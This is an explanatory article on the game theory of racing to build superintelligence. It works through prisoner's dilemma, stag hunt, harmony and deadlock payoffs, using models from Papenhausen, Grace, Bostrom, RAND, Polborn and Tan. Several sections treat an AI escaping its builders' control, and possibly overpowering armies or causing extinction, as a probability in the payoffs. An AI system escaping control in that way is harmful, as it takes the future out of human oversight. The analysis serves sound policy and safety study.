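# When stopping a race is an equilibrium, and how a superintelligent third player changes the game

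## Races, equilibria and what it means for everyone to be worse off

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Strategists have applied it to military rivalry since the 1950s, because rivals who each spend heavily to get ahead may all finish poorer and less safe than when they began. Any contest to build a technology that would be dangerous in a rival's hands can end the same way. In recent years people have described the development of superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans in almost every domain, as such a race.

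A race leaves everyone worse off if each racer does worse when all of them race than when all of them stop. Whether they could stop and stay stopped depends instead on what one of them would gain by racing while the others stop. A table with four numbers is enough to show both the loss from racing and the gain from racing alone.

### The race game

The simplest race game has two players. Each chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, either to race, which means building the technology as fast as possible, or to stop. Four letters stand for what a player gets in the four possible cases.

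| | Rival stops | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Player stops** | R | S |
| **Player races** | T | P |

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), R is the "reward" for joint restraint, T the "temptation" to break it, S the "sucker" payoff and P the "punishment" when nobody holds back. A payoff measures how good an outcome is by the player's own standards, which need not be selfish. A government that cares about its rival's citizens, for example, counts their losses in its own payoffs. The type of game depends only on how each player ranks its own four payoffs, not on how one player's payoffs compare with the other's.

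Suppose two states, A and B, can each build a weapon at a cost of 2. If only one builds it, that state will use it to seize land and industry worth 5, for a net gain of 3. The other state loses 6, because war also destroys things. If both build, the weapons cancel out and each state loses the 2 it spent. If neither builds, each gets 0. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

| | B stops | B races |
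|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 0, 0 | −6, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, −6 | −2, −2 |

If B stops, A gets 0 by stopping and 3 by racing, so racing is A's *best reply*, the choice with the highest payoff against a given choice by the rival. If B races, A gets −6 by stopping and −2 by racing, so racing is again the best reply. Racing is therefore a *dominant strategy*, a choice that is the best reply to everything the rival might do. A can see this without guessing B's intentions or even knowing B's payoffs. B reasons the same way, so both race and each gets −2, when each would have got 0 if both had stopped.

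This game, with payoffs in the order T > R > P > S, is the prisoner's dilemma. The name comes from Albert Tucker's story of two prisoners, each better off confessing whatever the other does, though both would prefer joint silence to joint confession. The game is slightly older than the name. In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, working for the RAND Corporation, a military research institute, had two colleagues play it a hundred times. They wanted to know whether players would arrive at what game theorists now call a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. In the table, both states racing is a Nash equilibrium, since a state that stopped alone would fall from −2 to −6. Both stopping is not, since either state could rise from 0 to 3 by racing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Flood and Dresher seem to have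 thought that the game counted against treating equilibria as the natural solutions of games.

### Changing one number

Now suppose war destroys most of what the attacker hopes to capture, so that a lone builder seizes only 1 instead of 5 and has a net loss of 1 after paying for the weapon. The victim still loses 6, and all other payoffs are unchanged.

| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 0, 0 | −6, −1 |
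| **A races** | −1, −6 | −2, −2 |

If its rival races, a state still does best by racing, because −2 is better than −6. But if its rival stops, the state does better by stopping too, since it gets 0 rather than −1. Neither choice is dominant, and the game has two Nash equilibria, one in which both states race and one in which both stop. Both states prefer the one in which they stop. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, an assurance game or a trust dilemma, and it requires that R > T, P > S and R > P. Which equilibrium the states reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

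Other changes to the example remove the difficulty. If a lone builder could take only 1 from its rival, and the rival lost no more than that, a state would do better to accept the loss than to spend 2 on matching the weapon. Stopping would then be the best reply whatever the rival did, which makes this a harmony game. If instead the payoffs are those in the first table, but the weapons programme also yields civilian technology worth 3 to whoever runs it, racing remains dominant. Each state now gets 1 when both race, which is more than the 0 it gets when both stop. This game is called deadlock, and a treaty to stop would leave both states worse off.

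| Game | Best reply to a rival that stops | Best reply to a rival that races | What both prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | race (T > R) | race (P > S) | both stopping (R > P) |
| Stag hunt | stop (R > T) | race (P > S) | both stopping (R > P) |
| Harmony game | stop (R > T) | stop (S > P) | both stopping (R > P) |
| Deadlock | race (T > R) | race (P > S) | both racing (P > R) |

The last entry for the harmony game assumes that a player that stops never benefits from its rival's racing, which is reasonable for a race.

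Four different payoffs can be ranked in 24 ways. Swapping the names of the two choices groups these rankings into pairs, which leaves 12 distinct symmetric games. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts from those 12 and builds test scenarios for language models on six of the best known. One of the six is chicken, in which the best reply to a racer is to stop and the best reply to a stopper is to race. The paper also suggests that a verbal description does little to fix the order of the payoffs. A language model matched published descriptions of AI risks to the six games, and the 604 risks that involved several actors fitted three games each on average. The matching was deliberately generous, which raises that average. Still, a phrase like "each side fears falling behind" fits the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt equally well, because it implies only that P > S.

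### Better for everyone, and stable

One outcome *Pareto-dominates* another when it is better for at least one player and worse for none. An outcome is *Pareto-optimal* when no other outcome Pareto-dominates it. Both terms depend on which players are included. The tables above, for example, don't include people in a third country who would suffer from the war.

Both players stopping is Pareto-optimal in the prisoner's dilemma and in the stag hunt. In the stag hunt it is the only Pareto-optimal outcome, since R is the highest payoff anyone can get. In the prisoner's dilemma, every outcome except both players racing is Pareto-optimal. The two outcomes where only one player races qualify because any other outcome would leave that player worse off.

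In a prisoner's dilemma, if T is so large that the average of T and S exceeds R, players who may choose at random can both expect more from a suitable gamble than from stopping together. This does not happen in the arms example, where the average is −1.5 and stopping together gives 0, and it never happens in a stag hunt.

"All are worse off if all race" means R > P. "Stopping is an equilibrium" means R ≥ T. If R = T, stopping is still an equilibrium, but a player neither gains nor loses by leaving it. If R > T, each player has a reason to stay. Comparing R with P changes both players' choices, while comparing R with T changes only one player's. A prisoner's dilemma satisfies R > P but violates R ≥ T, while a stag hunt satisfies both. In both tables above, the race lowers each state's payoff by 2, yet an agreement to stop would hold in one and collapse in the other, so the amount of damage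 a race does is not evidence that it can stop.

Some critics, including Robert Sugden and Ken Binmore, have concluded that the prisoner's dilemma is a bad model of cooperation problems because its cooperative outcome is not an equilibrium, so the "problem" has no solution. They are right about the game as written, but practical remedies replace it with another game. For example, a penalty of 4 on a state that races while its rival keeps an agreement to stop lowers T from 3 to −1, which turns the first table into the second.

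For stopping together to be an equilibrium, R ≥ T also has to hold for each player separately. Give A the payoffs of the first table and B those of the second. A races whatever B does. B would stop if A did, but B can work out that A will race, so B races too and each gets −2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this case a "common knowledge" prisoner's dilemma, because the argument depends on B knowing A's preferences and knowing that A is rational.

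### From a deer hunt to disarmament

The stag hunt takes its name from a passage in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*, an eighteenth-century conjecture about how society began. To catch a deer, every hunter had to stay at his post. If a hare came within reach of one of them, he went after it and cared little that his companions lost the deer. Rousseau's explanation was that these early men hardly thought about the next day.

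In *The Stag Hunt*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms (2001) calls the stag hunt "a story that became a game" and notes that the story doesn't specify what a hare is worth or how likely the hunt is to succeed. A typical modern version assigns a payoff of 4 for a share of the stag, 3 for a hare, and 0 for waiting at one's post after the others have left. With those payoffs, a hunter who trusts his companions has no reason to chase the hare, so the hunt now fails because of doubt about the others rather than impulse.

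In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether such doubt could reinforce itself until two rational players fought a war that neither wanted. In his example, a householder with a gun comes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would rather the burglar left quietly, but each may shoot for fear that the other is about to. Schelling's payoff table gives each side 1 if neither attacks and 0 if both do. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 0.5 and the victim gets −0.5. These payoffs are ranked as in a stag hunt.

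He then added a fixed chance that each side attacks irrationally or by mistake. When that chance is 0.2 for each side, holding fire against a rival that means to hold fire still has a higher payoff than attacking, 0.64 compared with 0.4. At 0.8, the payoffs become 0.1 for T, 0.04 for R, 0 for P and −0.1 for S, which turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. In the model, either the basic risk is large enough to make one side attack, in which case both do, or the only attacks are the irrational and accidental ones. This contradicts the intuitive idea that fear would build up gradually, with each side growing more likely to attack because the other had.

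Surprise attack concerns the use of weapons, but the stag hunt can also describe the decision to acquire them. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis matched each outcome of the hunt to an outcome for states. Trapping the stag corresponds to disarmament by all (R), which every state likes best. Chasing a rabbit while the others stay at their posts corresponds to keeping one's arms while the others have none (T). Next is the outcome in which everyone chases rabbits, which corresponds to an arms competition with a high risk of war (P). The worst outcome is to stay at one's post while the others chase rabbits, which corresponds to being unarmed among armed states (S). The order is R > T > P > S.

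The two inequalities that separate the games correspond to two motives in Jervis's account. In a stag hunt, a state arms defensively, because it might otherwise be the only one unarmed (P > S). In a prisoner's dilemma, it also has an offensive motive and would arm even against a rival it knew to be harmless (T > R). Jervis thought states were worse placed than the hunters, even when mutual disarmament was every state's first choice. A government that is content today cannot bind its successors, and many of the steps a state takes for its own safety make its neighbours less safe, which is the security dilemma of his title.

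Jervis also found officials who ranked outcomes this way on their own. In 1903 W. G. Nicholson wrote a memorandum for the British army about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. He reasoned that if only Britain built a line to Seistan, it would gain a defensive advantage at considerable expense. If Russia built one too, Britain would have spent its money only to maintain its position, and if only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. Nicholson favoured building. He did not mention the possibility that neither side would build, and Jervis remarks that this omission strongly biased the analysis. In the race game's notation, Nicholson ranked T above P and P above S, which fits both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. To tell the two games apart, he would also have had to rank R, the outcome in which neither side builds.

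Arguments about AI often have the same gap. "If we stop, they will build it first" supports P > S, which is true in both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. The claim that each side does better by continuing even if everyone else stops needs T > R, and so assumes a prisoner's dilemma. Cobben and colleagues model races in AI capability as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. But whether T exceeds R for a lone builder of superintelligence depends on how likely its system is to destroy everyone, including the builder.

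## The two-player race with a shared catastrophe

In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026), an August post on the forum LessWrong, the philosopher Vaughn Papenhausen derives all four payoffs of the race game from the chance of such a disaster. Two sides can each build a superintelligence. If the winner's system is *aligned*, meaning it does what its builder wants, the winner gets W and the loser gets L. If the winner loses control of it, which happens with probability p, both sides get the doom payoff D.

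The result depends on several assumptions. If both sides race, each has an even chance of finishing first. The first superintelligence can prevent or defeat any later one, so there is only one winner, and only the winner's system matters for survival. Doom is equally bad for both sides. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, so L = −W. If neither side builds, nothing changes and each gets 0. Building costs nothing, and p is the same whether one side races or both do.

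If only one side races, both face the same risk of doom, and if doom is avoided, the side that races is certain to win and the side that stops is certain to lose. If both race, each is equally likely to win or lose. The table sets the payoffs at W = 10 for winning, L = −10 for losing and D = −90 for doom, so doom is nine times as bad as winning is good.

| Outcome for a player | Payoff | p = 5% | p = 20% |
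|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop (R) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It races alone (T) | (1 − p)W + pD | 5 | −10 |
| Both race (P) | (1 − p)(W + L)/2 + pD | −4.5 | −18 |
| It stops, the rival races (S) | (1 − p)L + pD | −14 | −26 |

When p is 5%, T > R > P > S, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When p is 20%, R > T and the game is a stag hunt.

### The threshold for stopping

The game changes at the value of p where racing alone is worth exactly as much as the status quo. Setting T = 0 gives (1 − p)W = p|D|, and so

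p* = W / (W + |D|).

In the example, p* is 10/100, or 10%. At that point a lone racer has a 90% chance of gaining 10, worth 9, and a 10% chance of losing 90, worth −9, so the two cancel out. Above 10%, a side whose rival has stopped does better by stopping too. Both sides racing is also an equilibrium, because P exceeds S by (1 − p)(W − L)/2, which is positive unless catastrophe is certain.

Only the ratio of |D| to W affects the threshold. p* is 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, and 1% if doom is 99 times as bad. Papenhausen considers a ratio of nine conservative and 99 plausible, since doom means humans permanently lose control of the future and probably die out.

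L does not appear in the formula, although much of the case for racing is about how terrible it would be to lose. Whether stopping is an equilibrium depends on what a side could gain by racing against a rival that has stopped, and a rival that has stopped cannot win. L therefore affects only S and P, the two payoffs in which the rival races. The post quotes Hunter Ash, who argued in 2026 that nuclear deterrence has no counterpart in AI, because a country can retaliate after a nuclear attack but has already lost once its rival has secretly built an aligned superintelligence. Ash concluded that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%". But if L falls from −10 to −80 while p stays at 20%, S falls from −26 to −82 and P from −18 to −46, while R is still 0 and T is still −10, so the game is still a stag hunt.

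A worse L does make misplaced trust more harmful, so it raises the assurance threshold, the confidence in the rival that a side needs before it stops. Ash's secret project is an assurance problem, because it concerns whether the rival has really stopped. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Papenhausen also quotes, called any arms-control equilibrium around superintelligence extremely unstable, citing both the incentive to break out and the fear that others would act on it. The fear requires only P > S, while the incentive requires T > R, which holds only below p*.

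L also affects whether the race leaves both sides worse off than a treaty would. Suppose defeat by the rival's aligned system would be unpleasant but tolerable, with L = −4. The average of winning and losing is then 3, and P = 3 − 93p. When p is below about 3.2%, P is positive, so both sides prefer the race to a treaty and the game is deadlock. Between 3.2% and 10% it is a prisoner's dilemma, and above 10% it is a stag hunt, as before. At low p, a side with better than even odds of winning can prefer the race to a treaty even if its rival does not.

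### If the loser's system can also cause doom

The assumption that only the winner's system matters is strong, because it requires the first superintelligence to stop every later one, including one that the winner's rival has nearly finished. When a reader of the post asked about a game in which any attempt to build is fatal, Papenhausen replied that dropping this assumption could make stopping the only equilibrium for the whole upper range of p.

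If each system causes doom independently with probability p, R, T and S don't change, because at most one system exists in those cases. If both sides race, they survive only if both systems are safe, which has probability (1 − p)². At p = 20% that is 64%, and P falls from −18 to −32.4. S is still −26, so if one side races, the other now does better by not racing.

We can find where this begins by looking at a side that expects its rival to race. If the rival's system causes doom, this side's choice makes no difference, so it can choose as if the rival's system were safe. If it stops, it gets L, or −10. If it races, it has a chance p of causing doom itself and otherwise an even chance of winning or losing, which is worth 0 on average, so racing is worth −90p. Stopping is at least as good as racing once p reaches W/|D|, which is 10/90, or about 11.1%.

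The threshold for a lone racer is still 10%, so the game is now a stag hunt only between 10% and 11.1%. Above 11.1% it is a harmony game, in which a side should stop even if it is sure that its rival won't. In the basic model this happens only at p = 100%, where racing and stopping are equally fatal for a side whose rival races.

The gap is narrow because L = −W. For other values of L, stopping is the best reply to a racer once p reaches (W − L)/(W + L + 2|D|). With L = −40 that threshold is 33%, so fear of defeat can still sustain a race over a wide range of p. With L = −4 it is 7.5%, which is below p*. Between 7.5% and 10% the game is chicken, because each side would race if its rival stopped but would rather lose than add a second dangerous system.

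The result also depends on how much danger the second system adds. Suppose the loser's uncontrolled system causes doom only half the time, because the winner's aligned system often contains it. With L = −10, the harmony game then begins at 22% instead of 11.1%. If that chance of doom is below one in nine, the harmony game never begins. Shared flaws have a similar effect. Two laboratories that use the same training methods may both succeed or both fail. If their outcomes are perfectly correlated, the second system adds no risk and the basic model applies again.

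### Earlier arguments against the prisoner's dilemma

Papenhausen credits Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, with making the point earlier. Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) describes three games that differ only in what happens when someone builds. In the arms race, building costs 1 and a lone builder takes 10 from its rival, so T = 9, R = 0, P = −1 and S = −10. In the "suicide race", everything is destroyed if either side builds, and each side loses 10 plus whatever it spent. Neither side has a reason to build in that game, whatever the other does. The "safety-or-suicide race" has a 50% chance of ending like the arms race and a 50% chance of ending like the suicide race. Averaging the payoffs gives R = 0, T = −1, P = −6 and S = −10, which is a stag hunt.

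If the 50% in Grace's game is replaced with p, the race is a prisoner's dilemma when p is below 45%, a stag hunt from 45% to 90%, and a harmony game above 90%. The first threshold is much higher than 10% because extinction lowers a player's payoff by only 10, no more than defeat does. The harmony game appears because building lowers a player's payoff by 1. When doom is nearly certain, even a side facing a racer would rather keep that 1 than give it up for a small chance of avoiding defeat. Grace says that the numbers are made up and uses them only to argue that it is far from obvious that AI development is an arms race.

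Grace also questioned whether racing is the best reply to a racer. In another model, players divide their effort between speed and safety, and half of one side's safety work also benefits the other. In one example, an unaligned system has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and the rival puts everything into speed and is somewhat more likely to misuse a victory. The best reply is still to put everything into safety and give up any chance of winning, because this takes the rival halfway to full safety. If stopping likewise halved the rival's p in the running example, it would be the better reply to a racer whenever p was above 20%.

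*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) assumes, as do those who want the United States to race, that the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and put their own survival first. A system able to overpower every army would also threaten the state that built it, if that state lost control. Rivals who saw such a system coming might attack the project before it was finished, and the few people in charge could seize power at home. The dangers of war and a coup lower T even if p is small. In the running example, T is 5 when p is 5%, so an expected loss of more than 5 from these dangers would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

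Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. They illustrate it with payoffs of 10 for R, 2 for T, 1 for P and 0 for S, which they did not derive from a probability of doom. Their printed table matches their description only if the column player's payoff comes first. Read in the usual order, the table would make cooperation the best choice whatever the rival does.

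This result depends mostly on the assumption about survival. A state that cares only about survival and is already safe gains nothing by winning, so its W and p* are both 0. Any chance of disaster is then enough to make it stop if its rival stops. This is a fair reply to someone who says that the United States must race purely in self-defence. The argument is weaker for a state that also wants dominance for its own sake, because its W is positive and p must be correspondingly higher for it to stop.

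Katzke and Futerman give an example that shows why such a state might race anyway. In it, the United States believes that its own superintelligence would have a 10% chance of escaping control, and that China has a 20% chance of building one if the United States holds back. It regards Chinese dominance as no better than extinction. Building therefore carries a 10% chance of the worst outcome and waiting carries 20%, so the United States builds. If it thought China only 5% likely to build, it would wait, even though its payoffs would be the same.

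### What winning is worth to the person deciding

Papenhausen's low thresholds depend on doom being many times worse than winning is good. One reader of the post objected that a superintelligence could give its owner the resources of a large part of the universe, so W might be as large as |D|, which would raise the threshold to 50%. The reader added that people who expect to die of old age within a few decades may see an aligned superintelligence as their only chance of a much longer life.

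Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) quantifies this motive, counting only the interests of people already alive. It assumes that they have 40 years left on average and that medicine developed by an aligned superintelligence would hold their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Under these assumptions, launching a superintelligence immediately, rather than never, raises their life expectancy as long as the risk that it kills everyone is below 97%.

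This is p* with W and D measured in years of life relative to the status quo. W is 1,360 and D is −40, so p* = 1,360/1,400, or 97%. A person who dies loses only the 40 years they expected to have, so the prize is 34 times as large as the loss. By contrast, in Papenhausen's preferred range, the loss is at least nine times as large as the prize.

The 97% figure is sensitive to how people value distant years. Bostrom calls the calculation very simple and then adds discounting and diminishing returns to extra years. Discounting future years at 3% a year lowers the threshold to about 44% with the same mortality rates. If the new medicine adds only 20 years, the threshold without discounting is 33%. The threshold is higher for older people. For a leader with 12 years left, the 1,400-year prospect gives a threshold of about 73% even with 3% discounting.

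Papenhausen told the reader that most government decision-makers aren't taking life extension into account, though heads of AI companies might be. At least two heads of state have shown an interest in it. Semafor's *Putin, Xi discuss immortality in hot-mic moment* (2025) reported that a live microphone at a Beijing parade in September 2025 picked up Vladimir Putin saying that repeated organ transplants could bring "immortality" and Xi Jinping saying that people could soon live to 150. Neither was talking about AI, and a leader who also cares about descendants or a country's future loses far more than 12 years if everyone dies. Still, a government whose leader followed the reasoning in Bostrom's model would race at levels of risk that the rest of its population might find appalling.

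Life extension can also make L positive, because the loser gains many years too if the winner shares its medicine. Both sides then prefer a race to a permanent halt over most of the range of p, so the game becomes a Deadlock. A halt that ended in a safer launch would preserve much of this gain, but the model has no such option because each side chooses only once.

### Whose probability, and of what

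Several people who run or work at AI companies put the risk near or above the example's threshold. According to Papenhausen, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the probability at 10% or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that it is "not zero". In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Grace cites a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave 5–10%. If doom is 99 times as bad as winning is good, all of these numerical estimates imply a stag hunt. If doom is only nine times as bad, the survey range is below the threshold except at its upper end, which just reaches it.

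These figures differ from p in two ways. A forecast of extinction within a decade includes the possibility that nobody builds a superintelligence by then, so the risk from a system that someone does build should be higher. But forecasters are picturing the present hurried race, while the threshold concerns a side that builds alone and could lower the risk by taking its time, because its rival has stopped. Suppose that p is 15% in a race but only 6% for a lone builder, with the other values as before. Then T is 4, R is 0, P is −13.5 and S is −14.8. This is a prisoner's dilemma, even though everyone puts the risk from the race well above 10%. Such a gap weakens Papenhausen's inference from company leaders' stated probabilities that an agreement is feasible.

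In September 2026, Amodei called for slower AI development, and Altman and Musk agreed, according to Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate*. Their statements suggest that they would prefer everyone to slow down, but don't show what any of them would do if the others had already stopped.

Racers may also disagree about p. Suppose A believes p is 5% and B believes it is 20%, with the same W, L and D. A then has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma and B has those of a stag hunt. If B knows A's payoffs, both race, as in the arms example with mixed payoffs. A values this outcome at −4.5 and B at −18. Stopping together is an equilibrium only if *every* racer's estimate is at least as high as its own threshold, so one racer with an estimate below its threshold is enough to prevent it. The average opinion of experts therefore matters less than the opinion of the least worried racer, and people who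 think the danger is small are more likely to be racing.

This kind of disagreement can end without a treaty or penalty if evidence raises A's estimate above 10%. Grace compares the most dangerous case to eating sand, which almost everyone avoids without an agreement because almost nobody would benefit from it. If building a superintelligence were as plainly bad for the builder, Grace argues, spreading good information might be most of the coordination needed, apart from dealing with irrational people and those with unusual values. But A has reason to discount B's warnings, because B is better off if A stops, whatever the true value of p.

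## When the prize for winning keeps the race going

In the basic model, fear of losing cannot break up a mutual stop, because a rival that has stopped cannot win. But if holding back only means building more carefully, one side will still win and the other will lose, so each has a reason to improve its odds. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by the RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), analyses such a race between two countries. The paper uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks.

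### When careful development still has a winner

Each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. Whatever they choose, exactly one of them develops AGI. The country that gets there first receives W and the other receives L (A and B in the RAND report). If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country has a chance x, less than one half, of being first. If either country accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which represents dangers such as loss of control, misuse or war.

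In the table below, W = 10, L = −10 and x = 25%. The two values of c are the expected losses from a 5% and a 10% chance of losing 90.

| Outcome for a country | Payoff | c = 4.5 | c = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back (R) | (W + L)/2 | 0 | 0 |
| It accelerates alone (T) | (1 − x)W + xL − c | 0.5 | −4 |
| Both accelerate (P) | (W + L)/2 − c | −4.5 | −9 |
| It holds back, the rival accelerates (S) | xW + (1 − x)L − c | −9.5 | −14 |

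Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first by 0.5 − x, and being first rather than second is worth W − L. T therefore exceeds R when

(0.5 − x)(W − L) > c.

Here the left side is 0.25 × 20 = 5. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when c is below 5 and a stag hunt when c is above 5. Abraham and colleagues call the stag hunt a coordination game. Once the rival accelerates, a country loses c whether or not it accelerates too, so P exceeds S by 5 whatever the value of c. Both accelerating is therefore always an equilibrium.

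Unlike the formula for p*, this condition contains L. If L falls from −10 to −80, the value of c at which the game changes rises from 5 to 22.5. If both countries hold back, each still has a 50% chance of losing, and one that accelerates instead cuts its chance to 25%. So fear of defeat can break an agreement to build slowly even when each side trusts the other to keep it.

The result also depends on c being the same whether one country accelerates or both do, which Abraham and colleagues list as a limitation of the model. Suppose instead that the second country to accelerate adds another c. Each country then gains from accelerating only if (0.5 − x)(W − L) exceeds c, whether or not its rival accelerates. The stag hunt disappears, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma when c is below 5 and a harmony game when c is above 5.

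Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that advocates of racing may overestimate what a winner would gain. If W − L were 10 instead of 20, the game would change at c = 2.5, and a 5% chance of losing 90 would be enough to make it a stag hunt. They also argue that racing makes rivals more likely to race. That is a reason for restraint in a stag hunt, but not in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where the rival races anyway.

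At the other extreme, a state might care only about relative power. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a country's security as its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. The formula leaves out catastrophe, so racing is the dominant strategy if safety work slows a country down. The paper calls this a prisoner's dilemma for any positive multiple, but under the countries' own payoffs it is one only if the multiple is above 1. Suppose racing adds 10 to each country's capability. With a multiple of 1.5, both racing lowers each country's security by 5. With a multiple of 0.5, it raises each country's security by 5, and the game is a deadlock. In that case, the paper's claim that the race harms everyone depends on a standard of global safety that the countries do not apply. RAND's later models in Root (2026), *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*,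 include accumulating existential risk in the payoffs, where it could create conditions for cooperation.

### Slightly less careful than the rival

A real developer can also cut a few corners without abandoning caution. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) lets each player choose any level of recklessness up to a maximum. The most reckless player's level sets the chance of catastrophe. If there is no catastrophe, the players compete for a prize, and a more reckless player has a stronger technology. The parameter α measures how much a small advantage affects who wins. When α is close to 0, luck decides the winner, and when α is very large, the more reckless player almost always wins.

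It is always an equilibrium for every player to be as reckless as possible. A player that is more careful than its rival lowers its own chance of winning without reducing the risk, because the risk depends on the more reckless player. Whether the players can also settle on a more careful level depends on what one of them would gain by being slightly more reckless than that.

Suppose two players are at the same level, with the payoffs of the running example. If one becomes 1% more reckless, its chance of winning rises by about 0.25α percentage points. Winning is worth 20 more than losing, so its expected gain is about 0.05α. Doom is worth 90 less to a player than an even chance of winning or losing. If the existing risk is small, the extra recklessness therefore leaves the player worse off only when it adds at least 0.056α percentage points to the chance of doom. This threshold is 0.11 points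 for α = 2 and 1.1 points for α = 20.

Polborn proves that once α is large enough, maximum recklessness is the only equilibrium, however small the prize is compared with the catastrophe. In the basic model, a lone racer has to accept the whole risk p to gain the prize. In Polborn's model, it can gain most of the prize by adding a little risk, and its rival then has the same reason to go slightly further. A complete stop could break down in the same way if a small, fairly safe violation were enough to win.

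### Launching at an expected loss

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) describes players who launch an AGI even though they expect a loss from doing so. The model comes from real options theory, a branch of finance that treats the chance to invest now or later as an option with its own value. Uncertainty normally makes waiting worthwhile, because an investor who waits may avoid a mistake. Waiting is less attractive when a rival could take the prize first.

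In Tan's model the value of an AGI, V, moves randomly over time, and longer safety research lowers the probability p that a launch ends in catastrophe. The first launch ends the game. Let I be the cost of launching and k the share of the prize that goes to the follower, the player that did not launch. The expected payoffs are

Leader: (1 − p)(1 − k)V − p|D| − I

Follower: (1 − p)kV − p|D|.

The expected loss from catastrophe, p|D|, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. If the winner takes everything (k = 0), leading is better whenever V exceeds I/(1 − p), however large |D| is. But a launch has a positive expected value only when V exceeds (I + p|D|)/(1 − p). Tan calls the range of V between these two limits the "suicide region".

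If p is 20%, |D| is 90 and I is 1, the limits are 1.25 and 23.75. If V is 10, the leader's expected payoff is −11 and the follower's is −18, so each player would rather launch than let the other do so. If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, the lower limit would still be 1.25, but the upper limit would rise to about 226. Tan concludes that a worse catastrophe does not deter the race and only widens the range in which players launch at a loss.

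This comparison leaves out the outcome in which nobody launches, which is worth 0. Tan also uses 0 as the baseline for deciding whether a launch is worthwhile. In the race game's notation, R = 0, T = −11 and S = −18. If both players try to launch and each has an even chance of being first, P = −14.5. Since R > T and P > S, this is a stag hunt, and the race Tan describes is its bad equilibrium.

The same is true throughout the suicide region. A launch there has a negative expected value, so T is below R. When a worse catastrophe widens the region, a mutual stop would be stable over a wider range too. The game is a prisoner's dilemma only above the region's upper limit. For example, if V is 30, a lone launcher expects to gain 5.

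Tan contrasts this set-up with the RAND model, in which the countries choose before the race begins. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the opponent will accelerate by default. A player who cannot prevent a launch can only affect who makes it, so the size of the catastrophe drops out of the calculation. For nuclear deterrence, Tan instead assumes that waiting preserves the peace, so the damage from war stays in the calculation. If waiting preserved the status quo in AI, the damage from a catastrophe would stay in that calculation too.

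The default can be wrong. Polborn recounts that physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but also feared that Germany would get the bomb first. According to Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, Hitler had similar worries about a runaway reaction, and Polborn thinks these worries contributed to Germany's decision not to pursue a bomb.

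### Whether a voluntary pause could work

Within the suicide region, the race is a stag hunt, so a voluntary pause can work by changing what each player expects the other to do, even if the payoffs stay the same. Tan's discussion of monitoring supports this. A player who knows that its rival will be unable to launch for a long time can judge a launch on its own merits, and inside the region it would decide against one. Tan nevertheless argues that voluntary pauses are unlikely to be effective because they leave the payoffs unchanged. That objection is sound above the region's upper limit, where a player gains by launching alone.

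*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When there are enough firms, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that stayed out would still suffer any catastrophe, so it may as well try to win. But if one firm can credibly commit to going more slowly and safely, its competitors slow down too, and all of them can end up better off.

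A stronger argument for Tan's pessimism concerns how a pause would end. With V at 10, a launch breaks even once research has lowered p to 9%. Suppose each player is sure the other will launch as soon as launching becomes profitable. At that moment the leader would get about 0 and the follower −8.1, so a player with an even chance of being first expects about −4. It would do better to launch slightly earlier, when p is 10%, and accept a loss of 1. Its rival can reason the same way and launch earlier still. In principle this can continue back to p = 90%, where leading is no better than following.

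A pause that must end in a winner-takes-all launch can therefore become a true dilemma, even though at any moment inside the region both players would prefer that nobody launched. Tan does not analyze this sequence and leaves the best time to launch to future research, but warns that monitoring could keep the early stages calm and then set off a sprint near the end. An indefinite ban is less prone to this problem, as long as neither player expects the other to abandon it once a launch becomes profitable.

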